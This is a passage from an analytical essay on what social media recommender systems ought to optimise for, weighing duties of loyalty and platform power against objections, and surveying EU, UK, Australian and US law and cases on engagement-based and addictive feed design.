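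Financial companies can already owe fiduciary duties to their customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, is often in this position. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is no reason to exempt a company from fiduciary duties, since such temptation is often why the duties are needed.

This convincingly answers the charge that the two duties contradict each other, but it assumes legislators have already imposed the duty to users. Pozen told Fitch, who interviewed him about the article, that directors will keep putting shareholders first unless a reform leaves them no legal choice. Pozen and Tuch may disagree less than they seem to, because a specific enough duty leaves directors no choice. If the law only required a company to act in users' best interests, the company's lawyers could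 argue that users love autoplay. They would find it much harder to argue with a ban on notifications during hours the user has blocked. Tuch accepts that strict duties might cut off some of the companies' income, and says this may be desirable.

Khan and Pozen would rather regulate the largest platforms as public infrastructure and treat the data they collect as a kind of pollution that governments could tax. They fear that a duty of loyalty would take the place of such reforms, whereas Balkin says the duty is no substitute for competition law. This disagreement is about political strategy and doesn't refute the moral argument. If a business model makes loyalty impossible, the company has a reason to change the model. It can't use the model as an excuse for disloyalty, just as a doctor whom a drug company pays for each prescription can't use the payments as one.

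### Power over public attention

So far, no argument has given platforms a duty to promote the public's good. Lazar offers one that does. His case rests on the power that platforms have over everyone's communication, including that of people who never trusted them:

1. Those who govern people's shared life must use their power for good ends, must have a right to that power, and must exercise it by fair procedures.
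2. Large platforms govern public communication, because they make the rules for it, put them into practice and enforce them.
3. They can't avoid this by leaving people alone, because every design makes some kinds of communication easier and others harder.
4. Therefore, they must design their feeds to serve people's interests in communicating, with proper authority and by fair procedures.

Lazar compares platforms to an authority that decides what language a community speaks, can watch how people use it, and can change it for everyone at any time. The authority would share responsibility for any problems the language caused in people's conversations, even if it had never stopped anyone from speaking.

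The interests he has in mind include gaining knowledge, acting together, finding a community, being listened to and being entertained. He adds a collective good, civic robustness, which is how well public communication helps people come together in response to those who have power over them. He chooses goods that people can value whatever their politics. These goods would help in judging the furious post about a corrupt mayor, but they would not settle what it is worth. Exposing the mayor helps people hold the powerful to account, but hostility can wear away the tolerance they need to act together.

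Lazar also treats attention as a scarce good that platforms should share out fairly. If a feed has 35 places, every post that gets one keeps another out. He borrows a principle that the philosopher John Rawls applied to jobs, that people's chances should depend on their talent and effort, not on irrelevant facts such as their race.

The second premise is the most open to doubt. Newspaper editors also decide what thousands of people read, and most of us think they may fill the front page as they like. Large platforms differ because they also set the terms on which people talk to one another, and people can't easily move their conversations elsewhere. Netflix recommends programmes but doesn't host a public debate about them, so the argument applies to it only weakly. It hardly applies to a small forum for model railways, whose members could easily set up another one.

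### Users agreed to this, and they can leave

A platform could reply that its users have accepted its terms. If Maya has agreed to a feed that maximises engagement, and can delete the app at any time, it seems odd to say that the company wrongs her by providing that feed.

Real consent removes some complaints, since a platform does not betray an informed adult by giving them the gripping feed they want. But Richards and Hartzog argue that the consent platforms obtain is mostly a fiction, because nobody reads the notices and companies design the screens on which people choose. They would also stop companies from asking users to waive certain protections. Otherwise, companies might escape the duty of loyalty by updating their terms of service.

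Whether people leave is not a good test of consent either. Lazar points out that once most people have joined a network, someone who leaves because they object to it only loses access to the others. The American students who wished that TikTok didn't exist, but wanted money to give it up alone, seem to have been in this position. Staying for that reason doesn't amount to endorsing the way TikTok ranks videos.

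Maya's consent also can't cover harm to other people, such as the restaurant owner, who never agreed to anything. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* reports Richards and Hartzog's view that individual decisions about a privacy policy can't account for larger harms to society.

The objection is therefore strongest against the duty not to work against users, and even there it holds only if their consent is genuine. A company could get genuine consent by explaining in a sentence what the feed maximises and offering another ranking on the same app, with the same friends. Someone who then chose the engagement feed would have little to complain about.

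### Managers owe profits to the owners

Shareholders put up the money, so managers who give up profit for the sake of users seem to be generous with other people's savings.

This is only partly right as a description of Delaware law. Tuch accepts the usual view that directors must aim to increase the company's value for its shareholders, and may serve other people's interests only as a means to that end. But the relevant value is long-term, and courts presume that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interests. A board that made its feed less gripping so that users would still trust it in ten years would face almost no legal risk. Serwin, Richards and colleagues go further in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, arguing that Delaware law already requires a kind of loyalty over data.

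Directors get into legal trouble mainly when they say that profit isn't the aim. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan case, Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends while he expanded the business and cut the price of his cars. He testified that the company existed to do as much good as possible for everyone "and incidentally to make money", and the court ruled against him. Tuch quotes a scholar who believes that no other court has enforced the duty to maximise profit, except in company takeovers.

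The moral version of the objection doesn't count against the duty not to harm users or the duty not to work against them. Managers act for the owners, and owners can't authorise anyone to do what they have no right to do themselves. If it would be wrong for a shareholder to exploit Maya's weak moments in person, it is wrong for a manager to do it on the shareholder's behalf.

This objection has more force against a duty to promote good, because owners may have no general obligation to spend their money on strangers. But if Lazar is right that platforms govern, a platform that spends money on healthy public debate isn't giving to charity, any more than a government that funds fair courts is. He also compares optimising for engagement to burning fossil fuels, which is profitable only because other people bear some of the harm. To the extent that engagement is profitable for the same reason,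 the profit owners lose when a platform changes its ranking is money they could make only by harming others. Managers may still fear losing users to less scrupulous rivals, but that concerns how much the change would cost, which a company can try to measure.

### A duty to benefit people would be too demanding

If a company must promote users' good, it is hard to see where that duty would end, because the company could always run another experiment or help someone spend another hour better. The limit that Richards and Hartzog place on loyalty helps, since it means a dating company need not improve parts of users' lives unrelated to dating. But a company responsible only for the time people spend on its video app could still bankrupt itself trying to improve that time.

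A duty to do good need not be a duty to do as much good as possible, as the objection assumes. Suppose a company's current ranking earns $100 million a year. A second ranking would earn $99 million and add 10 units of welfare, on some agreed scale, while a third would earn $70 million and add 14. A duty to do the most good would require the third ranking, even though its extra 4 units would cost another $29 million. A duty to do a lot of good when the cost is modest would require only the second. Most people think about charity this way. They believe that a rich person who never helps anyone does wrong, but not that the rich must give until they are poor.

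Even the more modest duty would require a company to measure welfare, because otherwise it can't know that the second ranking exists. The company would also have to explain why it turned down cheap improvements.

A platform's size also matters. Richards and Hartzog note that strict duties could be costly, and ask whether the strictest should apply only to the most powerful companies. A start-up with 5,000 users may not be able to afford a year-long experiment, and if the duty rests on Lazar's argument, the start-up has very little power to answer for.

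### Nobody elected the engineers

A more serious objection to promoting the public's good is that, even if somebody ought to make public debate healthier, engineers at a private company seem the wrong people to decide what healthy means. Lazar, who takes this objection very seriously, imagines an AI system that governs all public communication online, promotes everyone's interests and shares the benefits fairly. We could still ask what gave that system the right to govern. If even a faultless system needs to justify its authority, an imperfect private company certainly does too.

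But nobody elected the engineers who chose to optimise for engagement, either. A chronological feed doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to write the rules on abuse. Lazar grants that it has one advantage, that nobody has to judge what any post is worth, but it also favours whoever posts most often and leaves users to do the filtering. Since some people have to make these decisions, they need a source of authority.

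User choice is the simplest source. Szymielewicz proposes sliders for preferences such as longer or more local posts, a "hard stop" button that removes a whole category, and a way to reset the feed. Maya has a strong claim to decide how many comedy clips she sees. But so few people use such controls that the default matters more, and Szymielewicz would base it only on interests users have declared and feedback they have deliberately given. Lazar warns that even if everyone used the controls, choices that suit each person can together produce a public debate that serves no one well.

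If outside providers ranked content, platforms would no longer control the default. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* argues for "attention agents" that serve users, unlike those of today's platforms, which serve advertising. People could leave a company's ranking without leaving their friends, which would make their consent much more meaningful. Lazar doubts that this would help with collective goods, because each provider would still choose what suits its own customers. He is more hopeful about agents built on language models, which could ask people what they want to see instead of guessing from their clicks. Providers also need an income, and one that sold advertising would soon face the same temptation as the platform.

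Neither of these gives the restaurant owner a say, but a citizen panel could. If organisers choose members by lot and pay them for their time, the panel needn't be limited to people with spare time and can include people who have never opened the app. A few hundred citizens can't rule on billions of posts, but they could decide how a feed should treat hostile posts that expose wrongdoing. This sort of judgement determined whether the post about the mayor received a value of −4 or +2.

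Lazar worries that most people don't want to spend much time governing platforms, and that companies will stage what he calls "participation theater". He thinks Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of the company's decisions, has arguably made some good judgements. But Meta decides what the board may consider and how to carry out its rulings, so the company has given up little power. A citizen panel would need to choose its own questions, and its answers would need to bind the company. A global platform would also have to decide which countries' citizens to invite.

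For these reasons Lazar relies mainly on elected governments. He wants them to set a broad mandate for public communication but stay out of everyday ranking decisions, because states are the most powerful bodies that the public needs to hold to account. A platform could then work at arm's length from the state, like the BBC, or stay private under rules that made engagement less profitable. This still leaves a gap, because European rules can change what people see in countries whose citizens can't vote in Europe.

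Until such a mandate exists, Lazar allows companies a temporary authority, based on their competence and the lack of anyone better placed. A company therefore can't use the missing mandate as a reason to keep maximising engagement. It should publish its rules in advance along with the alternatives it could have chosen, apply them consistently, and let outsiders examine the effects on the whole system. X has partly done this by publishing its weights, but the list doesn't show which other weights its staff considered or how those would have changed the feed.

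## What the law requires in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Elected governments have begun to write the kind of mandate Lazar has in mind. The most developed is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 2024. It requires platforms to explain their ranking, and the largest must also offer an alternative to it, look for the harm it does and reduce it. The DSA doesn't specify what any company must maximise, but in 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, began using these general duties to challenge ranking by engagement itself.

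### What the Digital Services Act demands of a feed

Five articles matter most for a recommender system's objective.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | State the main parameters of the ranking in their terms, explain why some count for more than others, and describe any ways to change them |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors, except small firms | Take proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security |
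| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the systemic risks of their service at least once a year, including those that come from the recommender system |
| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling |

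A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population.

A company could comply with Article 27 by writing that it shows people the posts they are most likely to engage with, and that comments count for more than likes because commenting takes more effort. Users would learn something from this, but the company wouldn't have to publish any ranking weights, so X's list goes much further than the article requires. The company also wouldn't have to reveal how managers decide which changes go live, although those decisions can override the formula.

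Article 38 is also weaker than it looks. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed would normally count as an option without profiling, but so would a list of the most popular videos, which can still maximise engagement for the average user rather than for Maya in particular. Companies can also keep the profiled feed as the default, which is what most people will see.

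Article 28 is vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on it. They run to more than 60 pages (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls them the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from what users say explicitly through settings, feedback and surveys. According to a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, *Protection of minors on online platforms*, platforms should not rely on implicit signals for minors unless they have assessed whether this is in the minors' best interests. This comes close to prescribing an objective for children's feeds. But the guidelines are not legally binding (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*).

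Articles 34 and 35 have the most force. Companies must assess risks including damage to elections and public debate, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The law therefore covers non-users like the restaurant owner in principle, at least when the damage is widespread. But if a feed leaves each user slightly worse off, by 20 cents' worth of time a day, a company could argue that the consequences are not serious. Of the three moral duties, these articles mostly enforce the duty not to harm.

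None of the five requires companies to adopt a particular objective, and there are good reasons for that. The same articles apply to TikTok, Google Search and online marketplaces, and a measure of success that suits a shop would make little sense for a search engine. If lawmakers chose a measure of well-being, companies would optimise for it, and Goodhart's law would apply to it as it does to any other proxy. A government that set the objective would also have a great deal of influence over what citizens read about the government.

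So a company may lawfully maximise engagement, provided that it assesses the risks and reduces them effectively. But if ranking by engagement creates a risk and none of the company's other safeguards works, Article 35 could require it to change the objective, even though no article mentions objectives.

### From infinite scroll to the ranking itself

In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system broke the DSA. This was the first time it had taken a legal position on a social media company's design features, according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can respond before any final decision.

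In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design*, the European Commission said it wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. It doubted that parental controls would be enough, because parents need time and skill to set them up. Its investigators used TikTok's data and risk reports, a review of the research, and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

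On 10 July 2026 the Commission said that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram also violated this law (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). Moon's headline overstates the legal position, because in November Ströbele Romero (2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*) still listed the proceedings against both platforms as ongoing.

These two cases were mainly about features around the feed. A company could add a pause after every 30 videos and still choose them all by predicted viewing time. On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to how TikTok chooses videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports officials as saying that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials also knew of no similar action elsewhere in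 the world.

### The case against TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose to look at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video may be harmless, but an official told Martin that a chain of hundreds or thousands harms people's mental well-being.

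A slightly greater interest in one topic can be enough to produce such a chain. Suppose that a sixteen-year-old watches dieting videos for 20 seconds on average and other videos for 18, and that her feed ranks videos by predicted viewing time alone. Every dieting video then ranks above every other video, so she sees only dieting videos until they run out. The formula scores each video separately, so it doesn't account for how a fortieth dieting video affects someone who has just watched thirty-nine.

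In its risk report for 2025, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when the videos break no rules, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). The company's main safeguard is dispersion, which means avoiding a run of similar videos on themes that could become a problem.

Whether dispersion works depends on its strength. If the system in the example multiplied the score of each further dieting video by 0.95, the scores would be 20, 19, 18.05 and 17.15, and three dieting videos would still come before anything else. If it multiplied by 0.8, the second would score 16, and only one dieting video would come before other content. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't say in its report how much repetition it tolerates.

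A worse problem is that TikTok rated the remaining risk as "Medium" partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so a count of removals can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme, as Isola points out. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, without showing whether their feeds changed.

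The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither assessed the risk adequately, as Article 34 requires, nor reduced it effectively, as Article 35 requires. Officials told Martin that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says tapping stops working because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over people's choice to see less of something. In the example, if tapping "not interested" took one point off a dieting video, the video would score 19 and still come first.

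The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. A spokesperson quoted by Ströbele Romero said TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe.

This would probably help someone who has asked for fewer dieting videos and keeps getting them. It would do less for people who never state a preference, since TikTok would still have to rank their videos by something, and likes and shares are also forms of engagement. It might not help someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, because their explicit preference would match their behaviour. Only a limit on repetition would protect them.

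Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence. The investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and studied some 20,000 videos with help from specialists in psychology, psychiatry and system design. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from checking their work. A Commission spokesperson said the possible effects include stress, anxiety, low self-esteem and worsening eating disorders. The evidence described in public is stronger on what TikTok shows people than on how much it harms them.

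That gap matters less in law than in a scientific paper. Articles 34 and 35 concern risk, so the Commission has to show that TikTok's assessment and safeguards fell short, not that a particular feed made a particular person ill. The company's own report makes it fairly plausible that they did fall short.

TikTok had also foreseen the problem years earlier. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had watched one video after another about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can say whether the changes would have made a difference to him, but TikTok can hardly call the danger unforeseeable when it was already testing a safeguard against it.

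A TikTok spokesperson said that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. Researchers could settle the factual part of the claim about control by having test accounts press "not interested" and counting how many similar videos they are shown afterwards.

TikTok can now inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes that figure. Computer Weekly mentions a reported hope of $186 billion in turnover for 2025, probably for the whole group, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Ströbele Romero notes that past fines have been much lower. The one on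 X in December 2025 was €120 million. The proceedings have no fixed deadline, and the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than punish the company. As of early December 2026, no final decision under the DSA has forced a platform to stop ranking by engagement.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission wants to protect children without depending on case-by-case enforcement. On 17 September 2026 it published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would turn parts of the Article 28 guidelines into binding rules. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired the proposal's provision on engagement signals.

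Galissaire explains that Article 9 of the proposal, on addictive design, would bar social media and video platforms from designing or running their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Because of the word "likely", a company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted to please its users. The examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting, and features that take away a benefit from people who don't return regularly.

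Accounts of the EU KIDS Act's rule on ranking differ. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommender systems must drop implicit engagement signals for minors. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, includes "profiling-based recommender feeds" among the things the Act would ban. According to Martin, the Act would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals. Under Martin's reading, a platform could comply by giving viewing time 99% of the weight and survey answers 1%. A rule that removed implicit signals would force the platform to build a different system for teenagers.

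How a service ranks content also affects who may have an account. Under-15s could not open one on their own with any service that has any of several risky features. Dreyer lists, among others, livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from beyond the accounts a user follows, and design that encourages heavy use. Every large platform now has at least one of these features. A service with none of them, perhaps one that shows friends' posts in chronological order, could apparently keep its younger users, which gives companies a commercial reason to build one.

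Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14. Use would be limited to an hour a day, and parents could lower the limit but not raise it. From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts but would keep the design protections until they turned 18.

The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to very large platforms, which, LaCasse reports, would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans, and have an independent auditor examine new products. The Commission would finish investigations within 90 days, whereas its officials spent two and a half years just developing their methods for the TikTok inquiry. The maximum fine would again be 6% of turnover.

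Dreyer points out that the proposal almost entirely regulates design rather than content. This gives the EU a legal basis for acting, since judging content has traditionally been left to national governments and their cultural standards. It also partly addresses Docherty and Biega's worry about imposing one culture's idea of living well, because countries that disagree about what teenagers should watch may still agree that an app shouldn't wake them at night. But what counts as "excessive" use still depends on culture.

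The KIDS Act isn't law. The European Commission was still collecting comments after its publication (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*), and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change or reject it.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is a consumer protection measure and would help adults too. Two days before the proposal, Isola expected it to require traders to give consumers accessible and effective controls for turning off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Because it applies to traders in general, it could cover companies that mostly fall outside the DSA, such as a streaming service that shows only its own catalogue.

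A switch for autoplay would not change the ranking formula. Maya could stop the next clip from starting automatically, but the system could still choose that clip because she finds it hard to resist. The TikTok case is therefore more directly relevant to what recommender systems optimise for than a rule about controls is, although the rule would cover many more companies.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create rights and duties. Neither proposal is in force, so companies can ignore both definitions for now, but that would be unwise for anyone designing a feed to last several years.

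### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank in Washington, objects that talk of addiction here lacks clinical evidence. ITIF is largely right about the terminology. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. *Digital Addiction*, the screen-time experiment, measured habit and lapses of self-control in ordinary users, most of whom would not meet any clinical definition of addiction. In its review, the Joint Research Centre was also cautious about the consequences of addictive design.

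The objection weakens the label "addictive" more than it weakens the law. Article 34 refers to well-being, and Article 9 of the KIDS Act would refer to compulsive or excessive use, so neither requires a diagnosis. When most people given a tool to limit their own use set limits that actually restrict it, a regulator has some evidence of excessive use, whether or not anybody is ill. The rabbit-hole case doesn't depend on the word "addictive" either, because someone who spends only twenty minutes a day on TikTok could spend all twenty on videos about self-loathing.

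ITIF's point is strongest against bans on particular features. Measures under Article 35 must be proportionate and effective, but none of the experiments described earlier switched off only infinite scroll or only autoplay. The Commission may be right that TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, but it would have better evidence if it first required TikTok to test this on a random group of users and publish the results.

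### Who has to do the work

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, makes the opposite complaint, that the burden stays on users. This is a fair criticism of Articles 27 and 38 and of any rule that relies on user controls. Suppose a platform has 100 million adult users in the EU, and 2% of them ever change a setting. If autoplay is on by default and the law requires an off switch, the other 98 million keep autoplay. They would go without it if it were off by default with an option to turn it on, although every user has the same freedom to choose in both cases.

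People may use controls more when someone guides them through the choices, as the researchers did in the screen-time experiment, but a company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to offer the same help.

The complaint applies much less to the KIDS Act, which would require platforms to design for safety from the start and prove that they had. It applies partly to the TikTok remedy. Dropping viewing time would change the feed for everyone, but relying on explicit preferences would work best for people who make the effort to state them.

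Rules that protect only minors place a different burden on adults. Galissaire notes that the KIDS Act's design duties apply by default unless a provider has established that the user is over 18. An adult who wanted the ordinary feed would therefore have to let a company check their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* (Schmon, 2026) that the Act would expand intrusive age verification and undermine everybody's privacy. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, told Reuters that the resulting large stores of identity data would attract criminals. The concern deserves some weight because campaigners and the industry rarely agree.

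Legislators could avoid age checks by giving the protections to everyone and letting people switch them off, but a twelve-year-old could do that as easily as an adult like Maya. If nobody could switch them off, the law would be treating Maya as a child. It is hard to see how legislators could combine strong protection for children, full choice for adults and no age checks.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

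The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act bases its duty to protect children on a list of harmful kinds of content. Services must use proportionate systems to prevent children from encountering the most harmful kinds, including pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from other kinds, such as bullying and violent material. The duty came into force in July 2025, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for a safer online space for children* (2025) records. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*.

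The duties extend to the design of algorithms. Under Ofcom's codes of practice, risky services with recommender systems should keep the worst content out of children's feeds and make other harmful content less prominent. A company can instead take other measures that are equally effective. If it breaches its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

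In effect, these rules restrict what a feed may show but not what it optimises for. A British teenager's feed may still maximise viewing time using permitted videos. This duty is easier to check than a duty to protect well-being, because an inspector can set up a test account and look for forbidden content. But it is less well suited to preventing rabbit holes. A single "what I eat in a day" video may not encourage an eating disorder, so a filter that checks each video separately could let through forty of them. Ofcom has some power to address this, because the Act's definition of harm covers the manner in which content reaches someone, including when people send it repeatedly, but the Commission's case addresses the problem more directly.

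In November 2024, the Australian government announced plans for a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms, including harm to mental well-being. This is similar to a toy manufacturer's duty. The government has also proposed letting users opt out of algorithmic feeds.

An opt-out resembles Article 38, and EDRi's complaint applies to it in full, because someone deep in a run of dieting videos would have to find the switch and decide to use it. A duty of care would instead apply to the default feed. If TikTok had identified repeated exposure as a danger to the sixteen-year-old in its own report, an Australian regulator could ask what the company had done about it, without having to decide whether each video belonged on a list. The drawback of such a duty is that companies can't easily tell in advance what counts as reasonable,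 since a court might accept a weak form of dispersion or expect a change of objective.

Both countries have also turned to age limits. Australia bars under-16s from having accounts on the main platforms, and the UK has announced a similar ban, according to LaCasse. LaCasse also reports that Australia's online safety regulator found in August 2026 that teenagers had fairly easy ways around the ban. Age limits restrict who may use a feed without changing what it maximises, so even a fully effective ban would leave the ranking formula the same for older teenagers.

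## What the law requires in the United States

The United States has no general statute on recommender systems like the Digital Services Act. Platforms' duties come from juries that hear injured users' claims, state attorneys general who enforce consumer protection law, and state legislatures, whose rules on feeds mostly protect minors. Platforms usually raise two defences. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields them from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects their own speech from the government.

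### Negligence and the K.G.M. verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google's YouTube for the depression and anxiety of a young woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, who had used social media compulsively as a small child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Meta's share is therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

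Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed them. K.G.M. sued over addictive features of the apps, not particular posts. Her lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 others by parents and school districts. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that these plaintiffs want courts to treat social media companies as manufacturers of defective products.

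The companies replied that nobody has proved that social media causes mental illness, and that children's emotional problems have many causes. The experiments on quitting Facebook and Instagram partly support this reply, since the average effects were small. But a negligence case is about one person. In California the defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and it can be one even if other causes, such as bullying, also contributed. The law can therefore deal with a feature that badly harms only a few users. But a finding about one person is less certain than an experimental result, because nobody can observe what K.G.M.'s childhood would have been like without Instagram.

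Zuckerberg told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people who weren't having a good experience would "keep using the product". This is the argument from revealed preference. The students who used TikTok every month but wished it didn't exist are fairly direct evidence against it.

The verdict gives designers little guidance, because it doesn't specify what a careful company would have built. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to warn of the platforms' risks, which a company could fix by adding a warning without changing its ranking formula. The damages might not force a change either. If all 2,000 other plaintiffs won what K.G.M. won, and Meta paid 70% each time, it would owe $8.4 billion, or about 4% of its 2025 revenue.

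On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. An appeal court could still overturn it, and the outcome would depend heavily on how the court interpreted the two defences.

A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements before it got past jury selection, so it did not show whether another jury would agree with the first. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October 2026 on undisclosed terms, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November. It was the last company in the case to settle, after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social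 media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). K.G.M.'s verdict remains the only one from the Los Angeles test cases.

### Consumer protection in New Mexico

A state that sues under consumer protection law has to show that a company misled people or treated them unfairly. It doesn't usually have to prove that an app made a particular person ill. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, held a separate trial in May on whether Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole.

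On 6 August he ruled that they were. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its safety features for young users (Chabba, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children*). Meta said it would appeal.

*Meta's Algorithm Needs Revamps, Judge Hears In $3.7B Trial* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a computer scientist testified for the state at the May trial that the judge should make Meta revise its ranking formula for minors to prioritise safety as much as engagement. Judge Biedscheid declined to order changes to the recommendations. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* quotes him calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational".

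He had a point, because "as much as" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale. For example, a formula might add predicted viewing time, in seconds, to a safety rating.

| Video | Viewing time | Safety rating, from 0 to 1 | Score | Safety rating, from 0 to 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 40.2 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 0.9 | 35.9 | 90 | 125 |

Both versions give safety and viewing time the same weight, but video A ranks first in one and video B in the other. A court that wanted to change the order of the videos would have to specify the scale, how to rate safety and who does the rating.

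Biedscheid also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone. He thought that an order about them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because these features directly affect how content appears. Riverfront Times' *New Mexico’s Court Win Over Meta May Have Changed the Game* gives another reason, that it would be unfair to restrict Meta while its competitors carried on. This is a sensible worry about a single lawsuit in one state, but it supports a rule that binds every company rather than leaving the features as they are.

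### What Meta's settlement changes in the feed

In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of designing features that addict children and of hiding the dangers. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The judge approved the federal settlement the same day, according to *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (MLex, 2026). By then, 51 attorneys general had joined the deal, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement sets no precedent for other companies.

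The table draws on two summaries of the terms for under-18s, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Term | On by default? | Changes how the system ranks posts? |
|---|---|---|
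| Limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook | Yes | No |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Yes | No |
| No notifications overnight or during school hours | Yes | No |
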